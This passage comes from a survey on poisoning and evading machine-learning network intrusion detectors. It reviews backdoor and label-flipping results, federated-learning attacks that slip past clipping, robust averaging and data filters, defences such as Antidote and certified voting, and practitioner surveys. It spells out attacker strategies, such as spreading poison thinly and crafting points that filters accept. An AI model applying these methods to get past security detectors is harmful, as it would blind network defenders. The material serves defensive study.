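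The backdoor was much less effective when an autoencoder, trained without labels, first turned the traffic into features for the neural network. It then worked 1.3% of the time with 0.5% of the training points poisoned, 6.6% with 1% poisoned, and 63.4% with 10% poisoned. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild traffic in general, and a pattern found in one point out of 200 contributes little to that. The detector's F1 on clean data dropped by at most 0.011 at these levels, so the operator would have had no warning even at 10%.

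Chathoth and Lee compared label flipping with backdoors on the same data. Their attacker controlled benign traffic, in most tests from a single device, and poisoned 2% of the training data. To hide one type of flood, label flipping had to change 35% of the labels, while the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Across all the attacks, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 39% to 98%. The comparison somewhat favours the backdoor, because the label-flipping figures are for complete success. Label flipping also lets the attack pass unmodified, whereas a backdoor works only if the attacker adds the trigger pattern each time.

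Some of the success attributed to backdoors may be ordinary evasion. Spelter and colleagues found that changing a single feature often flips a clean detector's output too. That can't explain why the success rate rose from 28% to 100% as they added poison, but it makes backdoors hard to detect, because a defender who finds a feature that flips the output can't tell whether anyone planted that weakness. Spelter and colleagues therefore compare the suspect detector with a reference model of the same design, trained on a small set of trusted data, and look for features to which only the suspect is unusually sensitive. In the examples they give, the poisoned feature ranked first or second.

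Once they had identified the pattern, they removed the network's units that responded most strongly to it and retrained briefly on clean data. The attack success rate fell to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning levels. At 0.005%, the lowest level at which the backdoor had always worked, 26% of attacks still passed. The repair depends on finding the pattern first, and the study covers one dataset and one type of model.

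### One round of shared training

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, describe federated learning for smart homes, in which each home's gateway is one participant. In each round, a server sends the current model to all sites. Every site trains it further on its own traffic and sends the result back. The server then averages the results,

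G = (n₁W₁ + n₂W₂ + … + nₖWₖ) / n,

where Wᵢ is the model from site i, nᵢ is the number of data points it trained on and n is their total. The next round starts from G.

Sites with more data get more weight in the average, so the six busiest Czech institutions would have far more influence than if all sites counted equally.

A dishonest site can train on poisoned data, or skip training and send arbitrary values. Plain averaging has no check against this, so a single site can in principle set the shared model to anything. For example, if ten sites have equal data, one model weight is currently 2.0, and nine honest sites return 2.1, the tenth can bring the average to 0 by sending −18.9. One defence is clipping, which limits how far each site's value can be from the current one. With a limit of 0.2, the lowest value the dishonest site can send is 1.8, which makes the average 2.07.

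Clipping works in this example because the nine honest sites have data that push the weight back up. A backdoor may depend on weights that ordinary traffic hardly uses, in which case honest updates don't reverse the attacker's changes. If the honest sites leave such a weight at 2.0 and the dishonest site lowers it by 0.2 every round, the average drops by only 0.02 per round, but by 1.0 after fifty rounds. The limit on how far an attacker can shift a centroid detector exists because ordinary points pull the centre back, and these weights have no similar correction.

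### Success by the number of dishonest sites

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested backdoor attacks on a detector that ten sites trained together on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They compared plain averaging with two defences in which the server holds a small set of clean data. FLTrust weights each site's update by how closely it agrees with an update the server computes from those data. RepGuard, their own method, scores each site's model by how similarly it represents and classifies the server's data, keeps only the best-scoring sites and mixes in the server's own update. The table shows how often the backdoor worked with a trigger pattern of moderate strength.

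| Dishonest sites out of ten | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 64% |

FLTrust did not help once two sites were dishonest. RepGuard degraded less, but even with one dishonest site it let half the attacks through. Each figure is an average of six runs that often differed widely, so the apparent improvement from three dishonest sites to four is probably noise. In one of the tests, an earlier round of three runs had overstated RepGuard's performance.

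The strength of the pattern mattered more than the defence. With a weak pattern, the backdoor worked 40% of the time under plain averaging and 10% under RepGuard. With a strong one, it worked at least 93% of the time on this dataset under every defence. The same happened on a second dataset, but on a third the defences cut success from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%. The defences at least force the attacker to use a stronger pattern, which should be easier to notice in the traffic.

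When Tusar and Sazid let the server test each site's model with the attacker's exact pattern, the attack's success rate fell from 49% to 12%. They argue that much of the reported success of earlier defences of this kind came from knowing the pattern, which no real server does. They also tested an attacker who knew about RepGuard and trained the poisoned model to resemble an honest site's model. This attack did no better than the ordinary one (39% against 40%), although it succeeded 79% of the time against plain averaging. Because the attack works when the defence is off, this is better evidence than most adaptive tests provide.

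### Where the other defences give way

Nguyen and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who has taken over a few household devices but no gateway. The devices send some malware traffic while the gateway is collecting training data, and the shared anomaly detector learns it as normal. They call this a backdoor, although its trigger is the malware's own traffic. The detector already in service did not stop the attack, because malicious traffic could reach, on average, about 37% of the volume of benign traffic before the detector flagged the window. In a test with 100 gateways, the shared model accepted all of the malware traffic when 20% of the gateways had a compromised device and the malicious traffic there was 35% of the benign volume, while still recognising all benign traffic.

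They then tested two defences with 25% of the gateways affected. The first sorts the submitted models into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller. It removed the poisoned models when malicious traffic was 30% of benign traffic, but at 20% those models looked like honest ones, and the attack succeeded completely after three rounds. The second uses clipping and adds random noise to the average. At 20% or more, the attack still succeeded completely after four rounds. The strongest noise lowered the share of benign traffic recognised as normal to 94.2%, which would mean 58,000 false alarms per million benign flows.

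Noise fails in a similar way when each site adds it during its own training. Differentially private training does this to limit how much any single example can influence the model. In Tusar and Sazid's tests, the strictest privacy setting reduced the detector's accuracy only slightly, but the backdoor still worked 73% of the time.

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule less sensitive to extremes. As *PoCQ* (2026) defines the usual rules, the median and the trimmed mean ignore extreme values of each weight separately, while Krum picks the one update closest to its nearest neighbours. Krum and the trimmed mean require the number of dishonest participants, which an operator can only guess.

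The best figures for these rules come from other fields. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), in which four participants predict engine wear, reports that a backdoor worked 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% under Krum. When two of the four participants were dishonest, the median and trimmed mean gave exactly the same bad result as no defence. Krum, however, keeps only one participant's model, and its error varied greatly from run to run under attacks that aim for general damage.

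All these rules assume that most participants are honest and that honest updates resemble one another. The second assumption is doubtful in network monitoring, where a university and a hospital have quite different traffic. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, found that the damage flipped labels did to shared intrusion detectors ranged from very little to severe, depending on the settings and the data, and that the attacks were hard to counter when the sites' data differed.

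A server can sometimes detect flipped labels easily. Muallem and colleagues pooled decision trees from three sites and had the trees vote. The 200 honest trees always outvoted the 100 from a dishonest site, and the shared detector's accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 points. A server with its own test data could also have identified the dishonest site, whose model was visibly worse once 40% of its labels were flipped. They ran the experiment once and expect plain averaging to hold up less well. In *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025), which also used network data, the server easily detected flipped labels but had more trouble with poisoned feature values. According to *AntiFLipper* (2025), clipping is unsuitable for flipped labels because ordinary training on them can produce updates of ordinary size.

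The assumption of an honest majority fails if the attacker spreads the poison out. In the language-model tests in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), Krum and another filter kept the backdoor's success near zero while most participants had clean data. Both filters failed when the poison was spread thinly over many participants, because each update then looked normal. Kamiguchi and Nishio show that if sites are of equal size, a fraction r of all the data is bad, and a fraction γ of the data at each affected site is bad, then a fraction r/γ of the sites is affected. With 2% bad data overall, 4% of the sites are affected if half of their data is bad, and 50% are affected if only 4% of their data is bad. Kamiguchi and Nishio's method for combining updates was largely unaffected by this spread on one dataset, but they tested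 it with accidental contamination rather than a planned attack.

### Ten per cent of the sites, how much of the data?

Tusar and Sazid report 84% success with one dishonest site in ten, while Severi's attacker poisoned 0.1% of training points. These shares can't be compared directly, because a dishonest site may poison only some of its data. If one of ten equal sites puts a pattern into 1% of its flows, it has poisoned 0.1% of all the data. The 84% result therefore doesn't show that shared training is harder to attack than central training. The dishonest sites also tampered with the updates they sent, which someone who only poisons a central dataset can't do.

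Nguyen's attack needed more data by any measure. With 20% of the gateways affected and malicious traffic on those gateways at 35% of the benign volume, about 6.5% of all the training data was malicious, assuming equal benign traffic at each gateway. This is in the range of the contamination experiments on autoencoders, probably for the same reason. The detector had to learn to accept a whole family of malware traffic, with no rare pattern to use as a shortcut.

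## Which defences against poisoning hold up as the attacker's share grows?

An operator who trains a detector centrally holds all of the training data, unlike a server in federated learning. The operator can therefore discard suspicious points before training, or choose a training method on which a few strange points have little effect. How well these defences work depends on the attacker's share, and some work better against a lot of poison than against a little.

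### How much false data an average can take

Suppose a monitor takes ten readings of the traffic on a link. Nine are 100, and an attacker has pushed the tenth to 1,000. The mean is 190, but the median (the middle value when the readings are sorted) is 100. If the attacker pushes the tenth reading to 10,000, the mean rises to 1,090 and the median stays at 100.

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the share of the data that an attacker must control to move an estimate without limit. The breakdown point is 50% for the median but practically zero for the mean, which a single reading can move any distance.

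An attacker can shift the median even with a share of the readings below its breakdown point of 50%. If honest readings follow a normal distribution and all the attacker's readings are very high, an attacker with 10% of the readings shifts it by 0.14 standard deviations. The shift is 0.32 at 20%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%. Below the breakdown point, the shift is limited, and whether it is enough to hide an attack depends on how close the attack already lies to normal traffic, as with the centroid detector.

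Measures of spread have breakdown points too, and these matter more for the PCA detector, which looks for the directions in which traffic varies most. Ten readings that differ from their usual level by −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.4. If an attacker adds 20 to the last two, the standard deviation rises to 9.1. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median, stays at 1. Its breakdown point is also 50%.

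### Antidote

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues designed the detector Antidote in 2009, after poisoning the Abilene detector. It looks for the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance, and measures deviations from a multidimensional median instead of the average. Ordinary PCA finds its directions with a standard matrix calculation, which doesn't work for the MAD, so Antidote uses a search algorithm by Croux and colleagues. The algorithm tries a range of angles between two candidate directions, keeps the best one and repeats the search over narrower ranges. Antidote then removes that direction from the data and searches for the next.

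The alarm threshold had to change as well. The original formula assumes that the residuals, the parts of the traffic that the model can't reproduce, follow a normal distribution, but Nelson found more large residuals than that distribution predicts. With the new directions, the original formula set the threshold so low that the detector would have flagged too much normal traffic. Antidote instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its centre and width with the median and the MAD so that a few poisoned intervals can't distort the estimates.

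On clean data, Antidote did very slightly worse than ordinary PCA. With poisoned data, it missed about half as many floods as PCA at every level of added traffic. With 10% more traffic, PCA's false-negative rate reached 28%, so Antidote's would be about 14%. Nelson also compared the detectors across all possible thresholds, using a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Antidote scored higher once the added traffic reached 5%, and its score changed little even at levels where PCA was close to guessing.

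The two detectors differed most when the attacker raised the added traffic a little each week. With 2% growth a week, PCA missed more than half of the floods within ten weeks, while Antidote missed fewer than 20%. With growth of 5% or 15% a week, Antidote's false-negative rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the added traffic became conspicuous enough for the detector to reject more and more of it before each retraining. These faster schedules worked best against PCA. Antidote is therefore more vulnerable to a patient attacker, though at 1% or 2% a week the attack progressed slowly.

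The 50% breakdown point applies to training intervals, whereas the percentages in these experiments refer to traffic volume. An attacker can add 10% to the volume on a link by altering about half of the week's intervals. This may explain why the crudest attack, which adds a fixed amount at random times, lost much less of its effect against Antidote than the most sophisticated one, which uses knowledge of traffic across the whole network. The sophisticated attack worked best against PCA and worst against Antidote. Nelson attributes the crude attack's success to its shifting roughly half of the data by the same amount, which makes the original and shifted halves hard to tell apart.

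These attackers did not adapt to Antidote. Nelson designed the sophisticated attack to distort variance, which Antidote doesn't use. In the thesis, Nelson leaves the worst possible attack on Antidote as an open question and argues only that a detector built from robust estimates is unlikely to fail completely. The halved false-negative rate is good evidence of how Antidote handles attacks designed for PCA, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who knows its design.

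### An autoencoder that keeps normal traffic together

Deep detectors have no median to substitute for a mean, but a designer can change what training rewards. An ordinary autoencoder may arrange its compressed data in any way that helps it rebuild the input, so it can set aside a region for attack flows and learn to rebuild those too. Nkashama and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2024 by adding a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

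L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖².

The first term is the usual rebuilding error for a flow x. In the second, z is the compressed version of the flow, c is a centre that the network learns during training, and λ sets the weight given to the distance between z and c. This second term penalises the network for putting a small group of attack flows in a separate region. If the network places those flows among the normal ones instead, it should rebuild them badly. The table shows the average F1, in per cent, as the share of attack flows in the training set rises.

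| Dataset and model | 0% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP, plain autoencoder | 93.8 | 82.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| KDDCUP, with learned centre | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| NSL-KDD, plain autoencoder | 94.2 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| NSL-KDD, with learned centre | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, plain autoencoder | 60.2 | 42.2 | 28.3 | 23.4 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with learned centre | 63.0 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |

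On the two old datasets, the constraint almost removes the effect of contamination, though it lowers the score on clean NSL-KDD data by about two points. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the most realistic of the three, it only slows the decline. The new model scores about the same with 12% contamination as the plain one does with 5%. The likely reason is again that attacks and normal traffic overlap in that dataset, and pulling everything towards one centre can't separate flows that already lie together.

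The formula also offers no breakdown-point protection. For any given set of compressed flows, the total loss is smallest when c is their plain average, with the attacks included. Nkashama and colleagues found on synthetic data that a learned centre drew a better boundary than one fixed at the average, so training evidently does more than compute the average, but nothing in the method limits how far an attacker could pull the centre. They contaminated the data only with unmodified attacks, so their scores are encouraging for an unnoticed infection, but they didn't test deliberate poisoning.

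### Throwing out suspicious points

The operator can also filter the training set, which researchers call data sanitisation. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, noticed that the strongest published poisoning attacks produced points very unlike real data. The attacks maximised the damage per point, and a point far from all the others shifts a linear classifier most. Paudice and colleagues trained an outlier detector for each class on trusted data, then dropped every new training point that scored above a threshold.

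Tests of the filter used spam and images of handwritten digits, not network traffic. The spam classifier misclassified 11.2% of messages with no poison and 19.5% when the attacker added poison equal to 20% of the training set. With the best filters, the error stayed at about 11.4% whatever the amount of poison. For a classifier that told the digit 1 from 7, 20% poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and filtering held it to about 7%. Most of the increase that remained after filtering had already appeared at 5% poison, where the error was about 6%.

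Two details weaken the result. The filter caught fewer poisoned points when the attacker only flipped labels, since these were ordinary points with the wrong label. In the spam data, with flipped labels equal to 20% of the training set, the error was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it. The trusted set was also as large as the training set, with 200 messages in each for spam and 800 images in each for digits. Paudice and colleagues say that checking a small fraction of the data by hand is achievable, but an operator with a million flows a day could not check as many flows as the detector trains on.

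Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, filtered the training data without a trusted set. Their detector, a one-class SVM, monitored the system calls of programs on a server. The filter runs DBSCAN on the data before training. If there is exactly one cluster, it deletes the points outside that cluster, and if there are more, an expert is needed. The poison ranged from 5% to 20% of the number of benign points. Without the filter, adding the malicious points farthest from the boundary reduced the detector's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, at some poison levels below 10%. With the filter, accuracy stayed almost constant as the poison increased. For one attack in a public dataset, it was 84%, compared with 85% with clean training data.

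The farthest points are the easiest for an outlier filter to remove. The other two attacks in the study used points near the boundary or searched for a damaging combination, and the filter also handled those, but none of the three was designed with the filter in mind. In the work on neighbourhood methods, Bhargava poisoned DBSCAN itself when it served as the detector, so an operator can't assume that it will judge training data correctly when an attacker targets it. The filter's settings also came from a search over data known to be normal, although Zhang and colleagues found that the same settings worked for several applications.

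### Poison that looks ordinary

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested whether filters can stop an attacker who knows about them. They attacked linear classifiers protected by five common filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of the data in each class. Older attacks, which ignored the filters, failed. The new attacks added 3% poisoned data and raised the error from 3% to 24% on company e-mails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

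The filters failed for different reasons. Some judge a point by the points around it, for example by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If the attacker's points lie close together, each looks normal, even if the whole group is far from the real data. Filters that compare points with the centre of their class are harder to fool this way, because 3% of the data hardly moves the centre. The attacker instead looks for the most harmful points that these filters will accept. The filters still reduce the harm each point can do, but the remaining harm adds up.

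Discarding the points that the finished model fits worst also worked poorly, because the attack can steer training towards a model that fits the poison well. Stronger regularisation, which stops a model from following individual points too closely, sometimes increased the damage because the model was then less able to fit the poison without changing how it treated the other data.

A network attacker would find this harder. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Their attacker could also set features freely within the filters' limits and basic rules such as whole-number word counts, whereas the features of real network flows depend on one another. But the attack aimed to raise a classifier's overall error, and an intruder usually needs much less. The result shows that a filter's success against an attack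 that wasn't designed to evade it, as in the studies by Paudice and Zhang, is weak evidence of the share of poison it can tolerate.

### What a guarantee would cover

Koh and colleagues chose the e-mails and film reviews partly because two image datasets had proved harder to poison. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had calculated certificates for the image datasets, which are upper limits on the damage that any poison of a given share can do if it passes a particular filter. Paudice and colleagues point out that the limit applies to the loss used in training, not the number of mistakes, and may be quite loose.

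A vote among separately trained models gives a more direct guarantee. Suppose an operator divides a training window of one million flows into 1,000 parts, using a rule that depends only on the flow itself, and trains one model on each part. If 900 models classify an attack as malicious and 100 as benign, the detector raises an alarm. Each flow an attacker adds can affect only one model, so 399 added flows can at worst narrow the vote to 501 to 499, and the detector still raises the alarm. The guarantee holds for any poison and any attacker, but 399 flows are only 0.04% of the window. Each model also learns from only 1,000 flows, which may be too few to recognise rare attacks.

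None of the defences tested on traffic in this section has a guarantee of either kind. The closest result is Kloft and Laskov's upper limit on how far a centroid can move, which they checked on real web requests. It holds on average, for one simple detector, and assumes that ordinary traffic never changes. For deep detectors trained on flows, operators have measured curves but no proven limit.

### When half of the data is false

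A better filter can't indefinitely raise the share of poisoned data a detector can tolerate. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why with a case in which half of the data is honest and the other half is an attacker's exact copy of it, shifted by some distance. On one link, for instance, 500 readings might cluster around 100 and 500 around 300. The data would be identical whether the honest traffic was at 100 or at 300, so any method that sees only these readings must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

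Charikar and colleagues found that, beyond this point, a method can still return a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is nearly right. If a third of the readings are honest, only about three groups can be large enough to be the honest one, so the list might be 100, 300 and 500. Poisoned readings that don't form a group of that size either stay near the honest ones, where they do little harm, or stand out. The guarantee weakens as the honest share α shrinks, because the possible error grows roughly as 1/√α. The error can be about five times as large with 1% honest data as with 25%.

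In the example, a handful of readings known to be genuine would then be enough to pick out 100. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points proportional only to the logarithm of m. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, a 2025 paper, cautions that earlier methods could produce only lists of rough estimates. Verified points can only choose the best entry on a list, so the final answer stays rough as well.

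This limit of one half applies to whatever group of data the detector uses for a decision. Few attackers can supply half of a million flows, but some detectors learn a separate profile, with its own median, for each machine. An intruder who controls one machine may supply most of that machine's traffic. For a rare pattern, a few poisoned flows are already a majority, which is probably why backdoors need so little data.

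The argument also assumes that honest data come from one stable source. On a live network, a second cluster of readings at 300 may come from an attack or from a backup service that started in August, and the training data alone aren't enough to tell which.

### What trusted data can and can't reveal

Trusted data provide the outside information that breaks such ties, so their origin matters. Data from the same unfiltered network may contain the same attacker's traffic. Public datasets aren't necessarily safer. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) considers an attacker who uploads a poisoned intrusion dataset to a popular site such as Kaggle, imitates the site of a genuine dataset, or bribes a data-labelling company.

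A defender can use trusted data to test how each new training point affects the detector. Nelson did this for a spam filter with a method called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains the filter with and without a suspect message, compares the two filters on messages with known labels, and rejects the message if it does unusual harm. One attack uses messages stuffed with thousands of words to make the filter distrust all mail. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the strongest version of this attack left only 4.6% of legitimate mail correctly classified. The method rejected every attack message, and the figure returned to 95%.

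The method did much worse against an attack on one particular future message. Even when the attacker knew every word of that message, the method rejected only a quarter of the poison, and the filter still marked the message as spam 66% of the time, down from 86%. Poison aimed at one message hardly changes the results on other messages, so the test has little to detect. An intruder who wants a single kind of attack to pass is in the same position as this attacker. Even without an attack, the method rejected about 3% of harmless training messages and reduced the share of legitimate mail correctly classified from 98% to 95%. It also has to train several filters for every message, which is unrealistic for a million flows a day.

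A larger trusted sample is of limited help because it can still miss rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in ten of a million flows, a random sample of 1,000 flows has about a 1% chance of containing any of them. Spelter and colleagues find backdoors by comparing a model with a reference model. Their method doesn't depend on the pattern appearing in the sample, because they change one feature at a time and record how easily each model's verdict switches to benign.

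In one poisoned detector, the backdoor used the rate of packets coming back from the server. That feature ranked only 21st by how small a change flipped the detector's verdict, but first after comparison with the reference model. The result was less clear when the backdoor used the total time between returning packets. That feature came second, scoring 0.889 against 0.914 for the unpoisoned packet rate, so an operator would have had to suspect both.

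The repair that follows didn't get worse as the poisoned share rose. After it, the backdoor still worked 26% of the time at 0.005% poison, but only 1% of the time at 0.05%. More poison may leave a stronger trace in the model, making the backdoor easier to cut out, but the experiments don't establish this. They covered poisoning of at most 1% of the data, by an attacker who knew nothing of the test. An operator who kept the original training data could instead delete the flows that show the pattern and retrain, which is cleaner but takes much longer.

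### Retraining later, and keeping old models

The retraining schedule can serve as a defence, because each retraining gives poisoned data another chance to enter the detector. An operator can hold new data back before the detector learns from them, and Kloft and Laskov suggested doing so for a day to measure false alarms. A longer delay gives analysts time to discover an intrusion by other means and delete its traffic, but it doesn't help if nobody discovers the intruder.

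Waiting before training on new data makes the detector more out of date. If an operator retrains every 30 days on data that are at least 30 days old, the newest training data are up to 60 days behind the traffic that the detector judges. On the Czech network, a forecasting model was clearly out of date after about 70 days, so with monthly retraining a one-month delay would just fit within that period, but a two-month delay would exceed it. Nelson's simulated detector retrained each week on the previous week's data without any delay, so the Abilene experiments don't show how much waiting would have helped.

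Slow poisoning also depends on each model being used to screen the training data for the next one. A model trained before the attack would flag the accumulated change, so operators can keep some old models and run them beside the current one. The old models need little extra storage, and to fool them too, an attacker has to start poisoning before the oldest was trained.

Old models also flag legitimate changes. On a network that changes as much as the Czech one, a year-old model would disagree with the current one about most of the network. If an operator rejected all data that an old model flags, the detector would never adapt. These disagreements are more useful for deciding where to look. If they lead to a single machine, as the sudden rise in the small Czech subnet did, an administrator can inspect it.

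## How far do laboratory results apply to deployed networks?

Filtering training data, keeping old models and certifying verdicts each take an operator's time, reduce accuracy or cost money. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how often intruders attack the detector itself, which is disputed. Some researchers and many practitioners think that published experiments exaggerate the danger, because real attackers rarely know the model, have easier ways in and face several layers of defence. Others worry that the experiments understate it, because successful attacks on a detector go unnoticed and capable attackers adapt.

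### Do intruders attack the model?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to judge by hand. The vast majority resembled nothing in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

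This sample is poorly suited to finding gradient attacks because it contains only pages that scored close to the decision boundary. A careful attacker using gradients would push a page well past the boundary, as Biggio and colleagues advised. The detector would then pass the page with confidence, and no expert would review it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove whether attackers compute gradients.

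Their argument about the attacker's effort is stronger. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The team in third place used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which leaves out the attacker's working hours.

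Real systems also surround the model with other checks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The verdict reflects several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer learns little about any one model.

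In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) make a case for NIDS similar to the one for phishing pages and spam. They argue that someone outside an organisation can't see which features its detector computes, their values or the verdict. An attacker who had broken into the monitoring system could try variations until one passed, without using gradients. In their view, the organisation would then have a problem that goes beyond machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that most defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources for little benefit in this field.

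This is convincing about gradients but much less so about evasion in general. In the testbed experiments, random timing and random extra packets alone got 39 to 53% of malicious flows through. An intruder can also choose a kind of attack that the detector was never trained on. Zaro's detectors missed such attacks far more often than disguised ones on both CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The finding that real attackers guess therefore doesn't show that deployed detectors are safe from them.

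### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. About 17% said yes, but only five described an attack on a model. Three of these were cases of evasion. In one, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. The other two involved image recognition in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. The remaining two of the five were cases of poisoning, including one in which employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

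None of the five descriptions mentions a network detector. The closest case came from a respondent whose model got worse because one family of malware was too common in its training data. A badly configured filter had caused this, so the contamination was accidental. Another respondent had watched users adapt to an abuse filter by trying out different comments to find what set it off, then sharing the results so that others could get past it.

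Five cases among 139 people are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because respondents can report only attacks that somebody noticed. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. The problem is worse for network detectors, because a detector that misses an intrusion produces no alert to investigate. If the organisation discovers the intrusion by other means, its staff will probably look for the stolen password or unpatched server before they ask why the detector missed it.

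In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners in many industries how much access outsiders have to their models. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could at least submit inputs. About 36% of systems allowed no queries, 16% fewer than 100 and 16% an unlimited number. Few allowed a moderate number, although most of the published black-box attacks the paper examined needed between 100 and 1,000. Image classifiers that companies offer as cloud services also seem harder to fool than earlier papers had reported, according to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*.

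On poisoning, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Of 16 poisoning papers, mostly on images, 13 altered 10 to 30% of the data and the other three altered more. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic.

An attacker can poison a network detector without access to the stored training data, because anyone who can send packets into the network supplies some of it. Some contamination studies do use unrealistic amounts of poisoned data. They put 10 or 12% attack traffic into a training set, and few outsiders could produce that much on a busy network. The backdoor experiments avoid this criticism, since some succeeded with well under 0.1%.

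### Benchmarks with faulty records

Most measurements of evasion and contamination come from a few public datasets. Two of these, KDDCUP and NSL-KDD, use traffic from the 1990s. Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that researchers still cite both datasets widely, although the traffic is synthetic and the records are redundant and unbalanced.

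The newer CIC datasets have other faults. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists errors that users found in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. The creators of both datasets used the program CICFlowMeter to turn packets into flows. According to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), an earlier audit traced errors in the program's output to a basic misunderstanding of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. The auditors also found that the creators had run one of the flood attacks incorrectly. Other researchers have since repaired the program and published corrected versions of the data.

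Even the corrected CIC-IDS2017 needs cleaning. Zaro removed 384,774 of its 2,099,971 usable flows (18%) because they were exact duplicates or had the same features as flows with different labels. Scans shrank the most, from the 230,869 scan and infiltration flows that Campos counts in the corrected data to 7,731 after Zaro's cleaning. Zaro had dropped the port numbers, and without them the probes in a scan probably look the same.

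Wrong labels make poisoning look less harmful than it is. Suppose 1% of a supposedly clean training set consists of attacks labelled benign. A researcher who adds another 1% compares a detector at 2% contamination with one at 1%, but reports the difference as the damage done by the first 1%. In the water-plant study, several detectors lost about half their F1 score with the first 1% of contamination, and an experiment with a contaminated baseline would miss most of such a drop.

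Harmless flows labeled as attacks have the opposite effect on evasion results. A detector is right to pass them, but the researcher counts each one as a missed attack, so evasion looks more successful than it is. The corrected CIC-IDS2017 labels some flows as "attempted" attacks, and its creators recommend treating them as benign. Studies that used the original labels couldn't do this.

Detectors can also succeed on some benchmarks by using shortcuts. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) found that simple decision trees separated the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 perfectly, and that flows from the same user were very similar. Campos noticed that some detectors were surprisingly good at recognising cross-site scripting in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even though this attack hides a malicious script in the text of a web page or form and flow records contain no text. He suspects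 that the detectors had learned a quirk of how the laboratory ran the attack, such as its timing.

A shortcut learned by the detector can bias an evasion test in either direction. If the shortcut depends on a feature that the simulated attacker can't change, the detector looks robust, but an intruder using a different tool would go undetected without trying to evade it. If the attacker can change the feature, evasion looks easier than it would be against a detector that had learned several signs of the same attack.

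Easy datasets also make defences look stronger than they are. The autoencoder with a learned centre resisted contamination far better on KDDCUP and NSL-KDD than on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and Nkashama and colleagues themselves warn that results on outdated datasets can be misleading about current networks. Short recordings have a similar effect. Ordinary traffic has little time to drift in the five days of CIC-IDS2017, unlike in the Czech data. A detector can therefore learn a narrower range of normal traffic than it could on a real network, which makes it look harder to evade or poison.

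### Tests that repeat the training data

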